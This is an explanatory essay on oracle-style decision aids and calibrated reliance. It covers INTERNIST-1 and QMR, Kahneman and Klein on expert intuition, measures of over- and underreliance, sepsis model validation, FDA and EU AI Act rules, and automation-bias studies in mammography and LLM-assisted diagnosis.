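# Oracle-style AI and expert judgement: designing decision aids for calibrated reliance

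## Oracle-style aids, expert intuition and the measurement of reliance

A decision aid helps a person make a judgement but leaves the decision to them. An oracle-style aid gives a finished answer, such as a diagnosis, which the expert accepts or rejects, and it takes no part in the expert's own reasoning. Other aids try to support that reasoning, for instance by setting out evidence. The choice between them depends on how well experts can tell an aid's good answers from its bad ones, and on how having a machine's answer always available affects their own judgement.

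### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

In the 1970s, Jack Myers, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh famous for solving hard cases, and the computer scientist Harry Pople built INTERNIST-1, a program to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. Randolph Miller (2010), who joined them as a medical student, explains in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects* that the program used a profile of each disease, with about 85 findings on average. Each finding had two main scores. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly it suggested the disease, and its frequency, from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had it. Fever scored 0 and 4 for alcoholic hepatitis because a fever alone gives no reason to suspect the disease, but most patients with the disease have one.

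To consult INTERNIST-1, a doctor had to translate the case into a vocabulary of 5,000 findings, type them in, and wait while the program slowly reached a conclusion. This typically took 60 to 90 minutes. In *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) ran the program on 19 difficult published cases and found that it did about as well as the hospital's clinicians, but worse than the specialists who had discussed the cases in print. They still thought it too unreliable for clinical use, and listed its inability to explain its "thinking" among its faults.

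Diagnostic programs had problems that better accuracy would not have fixed. Miller and his colleagues came to see that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability in difficult cases, so most did not need a program that took over the whole diagnosis. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and Masarie blamed this over-ambitious model for some of the poor uptake of diagnostic programs. Edward Shortliffe, who had developed the MYCIN program in the 1970s, restated their complaint in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991). Under the oracle model, the doctor answers the machine's questions and otherwise defers to it. Shortliffe agreed that this wastes the doctor's skill at observing patients and takes away the doctor's control of the consultation.

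The replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the disease profiles but made them available through a toolkit with three levels, which worked in seconds or minutes. At the simplest level, doctors could use it as an electronic textbook to look up, for example, which diseases resemble acute gout. At the second, they could enter a few puzzling findings and get a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count produced 135 possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining) at the top. A full INTERNIST-1 style consultation remained available as the third level.

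In one QMR function, the doctor, not the program, proposed a diagnosis. The program then critiqued it by listing the findings it explained, the findings it predicted but the patient lacked, and the unrecorded findings worth checking next. This anticipates what researchers now call evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against the user's hypotheses instead of a recommendation.

This history is limited evidence, because Miller gives a developer's account of why the team changed course and does not compare doctors' diagnoses with the two programs. QMR's sales also eventually faltered. Miller guesses that buyers had too little training, since even very capable clinicians could not use the program productively after a one-hour lecture. A modern system can answer in seconds, so the complaint about time no longer applies. The complaint about the doctor's role remains, and it is close to the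 contrast that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen later drew between outsourcing thought to a machine and using a machine to transform thought.

### Authority and implicit trust

The word "oracle" conflates two properties, and a system can have either one without the other. The first is authoritative presentation, in which the answer comes complete, without reasons or doubts. The second is that using the system requires implicit trust, which means relying on an output without any means of checking it in the case at hand.

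An aid can be oracular even when its answer is easy to check. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) borrows a puzzle from a test of creativity in which people look for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find it quickly. A program that printed only "sky" would be as oracular as possible, yet the user could confirm the answer in a second or two.

Credit scoring is the opposite case. Suppose a lender's software shows a loan officer a 12 percent chance of default, presented modestly as an estimate with no recommendation. The officer cannot check whether 12 percent is right for this applicant, because the applicant will repay or default long after the decision, and either outcome is compatible with the estimate. Records of thousands of past loans can show whether such scores are good on average, which is a reason to rely on the system as a whole but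 does not verify any single score. Implicit trust can still be sensible. Kahneman and Klein consider the replacement of loan officers' judgement by algorithms a clear improvement, with fairer and faster decisions.

The distinction matters for design because a remedy for one property may leave the other unchanged. Softer wording would not help the loan officer check anything. Verifiability, meaning how easily a user can check a particular output, is also a matter of degree. A biopsy could confirm some of INTERNIST-1's diagnoses, but it would take time and cause discomfort. Even when a check is easy, people may not perform it. Kahneman and Klein recall a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Simple addition shows that the intuitive answer, 10 cents for the ball, is wrong, because the total would then be $1.20. Yet about half the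 students at top American universities gave a wrong intuitive answer, as did about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Experts who overrule an aid often do so on intuition, so it matters what intuition is and when it works. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have to decide without time to compare options. The commanders usually considered only one course of action, not two as the researchers had expected. A commander recognised the kind of fire from patterns learned over more than a decade of experience, and this brought a plausible action to mind. He then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work, he did it. If it had a flaw, he modified it, and if he could not easily fix the flaw, he moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein called this the recognition-primed decision.

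Experts may be unaware of the cues behind such recognition. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. Researchers identified the cues by interviewing the nurses about particular incidents. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. This strengthens Shortliffe's point about wasted observation, because an oracle-style program can use only the findings that someone enters, and nurses cannot enter cues they are unable to describe.

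None of this licenses faith in experts generally. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, beginning with his own as a young army psychologist who felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and whose forecasts turned out to have almost no validity. The two men expected to disagree and mostly did not. Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and they derive two conditions for trusting it:

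- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, that is, stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next.
- The expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and clear.

An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker meets the first condition because skilled players reliably find better bets, though they still lose hands. Forecasting the price of a single stock does not meet it, and practice cannot make up for that. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, and he confirmed them by feeling the patients' tongues. He was spreading the disease himself because he did not wash his hands between patients.

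The conditions apply to tasks rather than to people or professions. A review of expertise research cited by Kahneman and Klein lists physicians, nurses and auditors both among the occupations with real skill and among those without it, because they are good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Experts cannot easily tell which tasks they are good at. Their confidence reflects the coherence of the information rather than its quality, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy. This is a problem for any scheme in which experts overrule the machine whenever they feel sure.

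### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers who study decision aids use "trust" and "reliance" loosely. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) did much to distinguish the two. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

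Questionnaires are therefore a weak substitute for observing what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, so the self-reports accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. In an older experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation unexpectedly detected more of its failures in one condition than low scorers did (53.4 percent against 18.7 percent).

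Overreliance is following a decision aid when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Underreliance is rejecting the aid when it is right, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost their benefits.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) quotes a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the aid when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect. This definition works for scoring results, but experts cannot follow it as a rule without already knowing the answers. They can instead aim for calibrated reliance, which means following the aid more when it is more likely to be right.

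Lee and See distinguish three aspects of how well trust matches capability. Calibration is whether the level of trust fits the system's capability. Resolution is how sharply trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function and situation or only to the system overall. A doctor who knows that a program is right four times in five has well-calibrated trust, but that trust may have no specificity.

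### One hundred cases

In a hypothetical example of how these quantities are related, an expert and an aid each judge the same 100 cases. The expert answers first, then sees the aid's answer and may switch. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| Right at the outset | Cases | Correct if the expert never follows | Correct if the expert always follows | Correct with perfect choice | Correct for the expert described below |
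|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Only the expert | 13 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Only the aid | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Neither | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 80 | 93 | 84 |

The expert in the last column accepts all 18 of the aid's useful corrections, but also defers to the aid in 9 of the 13 cases where the aid is wrong and the expert's first answer was right. The total of 84 is still higher than the expert or the aid achieves alone, which researchers call complementarity. In a study that reported only accuracy, this would count as a success.

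The result looks worse when measured by the two failure rates. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the standard formulas, which include only cases where the expert and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of useful corrections that the expert accepts, here 18 of 18, or 100 percent. Relative self-reliance is the share of harmful suggestions that the expert resists, here 4 of 13, or 31 percent. Subtracting each from 100 percent gives an underreliance rate of 0 and an overreliance rate of 69 percent. The expert accepted the other nine harmful suggestions, which accounts for the whole gap between 84 and 93.

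Neither rate means much by itself. An expert who ignored the aid altogether would have no overreliance and would score 75.

Researchers disagree about how to count the seven shared errors. In a review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe a traditional view that counts every wrong final answer as overreliance if the aid was also wrong, which gives a rate of 16 of 20, or 80 percent. A newer view leaves out the seven cases because it is impossible to tell whether the expert relied on the aid or simply agreed with it. This gives 9 of 13, or 69 percent. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) likewise compares the advice with what the person would have answered alone. The 69 percent figure is the better measure of how the aid affected the expert's judgement, but it excludes shared errors that still leave patients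 misdiagnosed.

How often people follow an aid is different from how well they choose when to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only as the probability of following the recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good signals from bad separately. The expert here switches to the aid's answer in 27 of the 31 disagreements, or 87 percent. Someone who switched at random at the same rate would average about 79 correct answers. The expert gets about five more by discriminating between good and bad recommendations. The expert's reliance is still only weakly calibrated, because in disagreements the expert follows the aid every time it is right but also 69 percent of the time when it is wrong.

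Overall accuracy is a poor guide to those 31 cases. The aid is right 80 percent of the time overall, and in 62 of the 69 cases (90 percent) where the expert already agrees with it. When the two disagree, it is right in only 18 of 31 cases (58 percent). An expert who has correctly learned that the aid is right four times in five will therefore trust it too much when they disagree, which is when the choice matters. This is an example of what Lee and See describe as a lack of specificity in trust.

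All of these rates except the traditional ones require the expert's first answer. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used such a two-step procedure, at least in part. In ordinary use, an oracle-style aid may show its answer before the expert has formed a view, and then nobody can tell whether the expert switched from a right answer to a wrong one or would have made the error anyway. A more serious limitation for the study of experts is that 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, so most of the rates in the review come from people with no trained intuition for the task.

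## The case for trusting a validated verdict

An expert who cannot check an aid's answer may still have good reason to follow it if the aid has usually been right in similar cases. Kahneman and Klein accept this for credit scores. The same reasoning applies to many other predictions about people, and psychologists have collected evidence for it since the 1950s.

### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a forecast about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the statistical or mechanical method, someone enters the facts into a fixed formula and accepts the result. Kahneman and Klein recount that Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the two methods, on outcomes ranging from academic success to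 violent crime. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the human judges had.

Larger reviews reached much the same result. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gathered 136 studies and concluded that the formula almost always did as well as the clinicians or better. A meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent. The formulas did substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so the usual result lies between a tie and a moderate win for the formula. Even when the two tie, the formula has an advantage, because running it costs much less than paying for an expert's time.

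People seem to be good at gathering information and worse at combining it. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of formulas' advantage over people to consistency. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a person may weigh them differently on two occasions. Statistical analysis can also find weak cues that people miss. The expert's observations can still be useful as inputs to the formula, which may include an interviewer's ratings, for example.

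These studies compared experts and formulas, each working alone. They do not show what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer before deciding. In some recent trials, AI alone has done better than doctors who could consult it. Taken strictly, the evidence supports letting the formula decide, or at least limiting when an expert may overrule it. It gives weaker support to an oracle-style aid that leaves the expert free to accept or reject each answer.

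### Belief without a mechanism

Doctors had good reason to trust aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked, because they could observe the effects on patients. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before its mechanism was understood, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. A doctor might object that a good record is not enough, and that responsible medicine requires knowing why a recommendation is right, but medicine has never met that standard.

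Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing more lung cancer, and dying more often, than the comparison group. A plausible explanation from a machine could mislead in the same way if nobody had tested the machine's predictions.

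Much of an experienced doctor's judgement is also opaque. Doctors adjust treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses using associations they may be unable to state, much like the neonatal nurses who could not describe their cues. A hospital can run a program on thousands of past cases and count its errors, which is harder to do with a doctor.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this line of thought into a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses by a process no human could follow. Medical staff may still believe that a dose is right if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the program, and the theory recognises four main kinds:

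- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result is an artefact of the model
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgement of experts in the field.

"Most of the time" leaves open which cases count. The dosing program might be reliable for adults and unreliable for children, and a doctor treating a child needs its record for children. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. It also affects a doctor who has already reached a different diagnosis from the machine's. As in the earlier example of 100 cases, that doctor needs the machine's record in cases where doctor and machine disagree, rather than its overall record.

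Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation software offers a better foundation. Such software may produce a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a diagnosis, but the doctor then needs a reason to believe the heatmap is accurate, so the opacity has moved from the first program to the second. This is a good argument against treating an explanation as proof, though the two philosophers are not quite consistent about transparency. They say that their theory does not require it, and later call it necessary but insufficient for establishing reliability. The more modest claim, that explanations may add to the evidence from testing but cannot replace it, does not depend on which position is right.

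Durán and Jongsma also do not extend their defence to decisions about how to act on a verdict. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both believe the prediction and put safety first. For treatment decisions, Durán and Jongsma want software to rank the suitable options, with information about risks, so that doctor and patient can choose according to the patient's values. Their argument therefore gives much stronger support to an oracle that predicts than to one that prescribes. A review of the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), reaches the related conclusion that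 the case against autonomous black-box systems is compelling but does not apply to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

The comparison with drugs has limits too. A drug trial usually measures what happens to patients who take the drug, but many model validations measure only whether the predictions come true. An accurate prediction does not help a patient if it arrives too late or nobody can act on it. Aspirin is also chemically the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on how local staff order tests and keep records.

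### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised an objection to following a formula. A formula may reliably predict whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but a person sees at once that the man is unlikely to go.

Everyone accepts the broken-leg example, but people disagree about how often experts really have such a fact. When a question has two possible answers, overruling an aid improves accuracy only in a set of cases where the aid is wrong more than half the time. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100. An expert who correctly overrules it in three cases because of facts like the broken leg raises the total to 83. If the expert also overrules it on a hunch in 20 other cases, and the aid was right in 12 of them, this gains eight correct answers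 and loses 12. The total falls to 79, one fewer than the aid gets alone.

The best reply to the objection is therefore to limit overrides rather than forbid them. A strong feeling that the model is wrong is poor evidence, because confidence tracks accuracy only loosely. A broken leg, by contrast, is a specific fact that would settle the case and that the model did not use. A hospital could ask doctors to write down such a fact whenever they overrule the aid, and later count how often they were right. Facts that recur could become inputs to the next version of the model. A model that uses all of a patient's notes should also miss fewer such facts than a short formula does, although it cannot use what nobody has written down.

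Even a decision aid that doesn't explain its reasoning should list the facts it used and those it lacked. Suppose a sepsis model flags a patient partly because of a high white-cell count, and the doctor knows that steroids caused it. If the model's inputs included the white-cell count but not the steroids, this is a broken-leg case, in which the doctor has a relevant fact that the model lacked and so has reason to overrule it. If the model already allowed for the steroids, overruling it because of them would count the same fact twice. The doctor cannot tell which is true from the verdict alone.

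### Whether a track record transfers to a new hospital

A model's track record covers only the patients and places it was tested on. The best-known cautionary example is a proprietary sepsis model that Epic Systems, an electronic health records vendor, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it to alert staff to patients at risk. External researchers, including a University of Michigan team in 2021, then found that it performed poorly.

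These studies usually use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure performance. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations of the first Epic model. One possible cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well in development while giving the doctor little new information.

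Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the new one. The old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's was higher at every site. The table shows the new version's results with each site's alert threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

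| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score (0 to 100) | Flagged encounters that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The alert thresholds are the clearest evidence that a model's record at one hospital does not automatically transfer to another. A score of 30 would raise an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A doctor who moved from Michigan to Emory and kept the same idea of a high score would misread the model, even though its name and display were the same.

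The last column shows that most of a model's alerts can be wrong even when its AUROC is good. Out of 1,000 encounters in Michigan, about 41 involve sepsis. The model flags 25 of them and misses 16. It also wrongly flags about 163 of the 959 encounters without sepsis, so only 25 of its 188 flags are correct. Such an alert may be a good reason to examine the patient, but accepting it as a diagnosis would be a mistake. The model also produces a new score every 15 minutes. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

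Even these results warrant some caution. The researchers followed Epic's advice and ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases, so the results don't cover those patients. The definition of sepsis also required a suspected infection, which the researchers inferred from orders for cultures and antibiotics. The new model's alerts were live during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made it look correct. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the hospitals introduced the model.

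Computational reliabilism can accommodate all this. Durán and Jongsma accept that a system's reliability varies between institutions, and point out that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. On this view, a system deserves trust at a particular site after it has been tested on that site's patients. Wong and colleagues likewise recommend that hospitals validate the sepsis model locally, plan for false positives and silence repeated alerts.

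This answers the objection in principle, but establishing trust takes more work, because each hospital has to collect outcomes and should do so again when the software or the patients change. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without any internal validation. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. Where a hospital hasn't validated the tool, its doctors may be relying on how well it performed on patients elsewhere.

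### How the law treats advice that doctors cannot check

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check software affects whether the law counts it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from that category, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, the regulator of medical devices, interprets the change. Software falls outside the category only if it meets four criteria:

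1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

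Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it remains a device, so the FDA can apply its device rules, which may require clearance or approval before sale. In effect, either the doctor can examine the basis of the advice or a regulator can oversee the product. Regulatory oversight resembles the drug model, in which a doctor relies on evidence that somebody else has assessed.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA (2026) recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show the doctor relevant unknowns in the case, such as missing data. This information would help a doctor notice a broken leg or an unsuitable patient population. It would not necessarily show whether the recommendation was correct, since a doctor can understand a validation study and still not know whether the algorithm is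 wrong about this patient.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how much disclosure it expects. A program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and the doctor has enough time and training to assess the evidence. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device, despite the large training set, because the developer does not give details about the independence of the validation data, show which variables most influenced the recommendation, or adequately disclose the inputs.

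Urgent advice fails the fourth criterion regardless of disclosure, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA connects this to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it, and expects time pressure to increase this bias. It warns that people may follow bad advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the system did not prompt them (errors of omission). Software that analyses a patient's records to detect sepsis and alert staff is therefore a device, according to the FDA.

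The January 2026 revision is more permissive towards software that gives a single answer. The FDA still reads the third criterion as covering lists of options and excluding a specific diagnosis or instruction. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce the device requirements. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. It may also give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The policy covers a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

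This gives some oracle-style aids a way around device regulation, though a fragile one. The guidance is not binding, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA changed its enforcement policy, not its interpretation of the statute. The law firm also notes that the agency does not explain how developers should decide when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. This gap is hard to fill because whether a patient has only one reasonable option is often the question the doctor wants help with.

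Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias directly. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limitations, interpret its output and override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much, especially when it supplies recommendations for human decisions. Awareness alone would not help a loan officer check a credit score, so a system could apparently comply while its users still had to take each output on trust. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

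## How a confident verdict changes an expert's reasoning

The American and European rules both assume that an expert can read a machine's recommendation and still judge the case independently. This may be difficult, because by then the recommendation is already part of the expert's thinking. Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram that software has rated as suspicious. The usual explanation of automation bias would have five steps:

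1. The verdict sets an anchor. The radiologist starts from the software's rating instead of from the image, and adjusts it too little.
2. The search for other explanations narrows. She spends less time asking whether the shadow could be a cyst or overlapping tissue.
3. Ambiguous findings take on a new meaning. A slightly irregular edge that she would have passed as normal now looks like a sign of cancer.
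4. Checking effort falls. Comparing the image with last year's seems less worthwhile when the answer appears settled.
5. Responsibility seems to shift. She feels that the software would share the blame for a mistake.

Most experiments record only the final answer. If a radiologist agreed with software that was wrong, she may have gone through all five steps, or she may have had no firm opinion and simply taken the advice. The evidence that experts follow wrong advice is therefore much better than the evidence about how the advice changes their thinking.

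The resulting errors are the two kinds that the FDA warns about. Sending a healthy woman for a biopsy because the software flagged her mammogram is an error of commission, and clearing a mammogram with a visible tumour that the software didn't flag is an error of omission. Van Zyl (2026) defines commission more narrowly in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, counting only cases where the clinician had information that contradicted the advice. This definition is fairer to experts, since a doctor who had no such information may only have been unlucky. It is also harder to apply, because few experiments establish what each doctor knew.

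### Wrong suggestions and wrong answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were told that an AI system suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

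| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the software's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, although they still misjudged over half of the mammograms. A hospital whose software is nearly always right would therefore learn little about its radiologists' own ability from their everyday results. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, averaging 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

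Each gap in the table combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The two effects can't be separated because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60 percent of them correctly on their own, for example, then right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient depended on the readings. On this view, the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. The high error rate could distort the result in either direction. It leads to more mistakes, but it also gives readers more chances to notice that the system is unreliable. After hundreds of correct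 suggestions in a row, they might follow a wrong one more readily.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* adds the missing comparison with unaided reading, on a smaller scale. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readings, this is weak evidence that long experience makes readers immune to the AI's errors, and Dratsch's most experienced readers were not immune.

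Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether an AI's mistakes still mislead doctors who have been trained to evaluate its output. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's advice unaltered, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

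Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent on this score, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 percent. The second group's averages include three cases in which it had unaltered advice. If its leading diagnosis was right as often as the first group's in those cases, it was right only about 62 percent of the time in the three cases with flawed advice.

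Sánchez notes that every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped, only that it did not remove the problem. Because every group also had the model's advice, the trial does not establish whether flawed advice was worse than none. A hospital would want to know that before deciding whether to buy such a system.

### Cancers that the software did not flag

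Wrong advice at least gives the expert something to examine. To study what happens when the software marks nothing, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham recorded the eye movements of ten mammography readers. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported the results in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). The readers interpreted cases without AI, and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AI errors were far more common in the final set of 60 cases than they would be in a clinic, with the tool missing 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marking 14 of the 20 normal cases.

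On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. But on the normal cases that the tool wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 percent to 39 percent. In one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers reported a false abnormality without AI, and only two did with it, even though the software displayed three marks.

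The order of the readings may explain part of this. Everyone read without AI first, and if readers generally recalled fewer women in the second round, sensitivity would fall and the share of normal cases cleared would rise. This tendency would not easily explain the eye movements, which, according to Sánchez, changed only when the tool was wrong.

Omission errors may also be harder to prevent. A reader can check a false mark quickly by looking at the marked spot, but has to search the whole image as if the software were not there to catch a cancer it missed. That search takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

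### Evidence for the five steps

Anchoring is the best-supported step, at least as a description of behaviour. In the brain-scan study, aided ratings were closer to the AI's finding than unaided ratings of the same scans.

Chen's team came closest to measuring checking effort. On cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, against 0.47 unaided, and the pauses lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These declines of about 6 and 4 percent are small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. A small loss of attention may matter a great deal when it occurs in the wrong place. Alternatively, readers may have looked at the tumour and judged it harmless, which would be a change of interpretation rather than effort. Average fixation rates cannot distinguish between these explanations. The tool also did not reduce effort everywhere, since median reading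 time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. It may have drawn attention towards whatever it marked.

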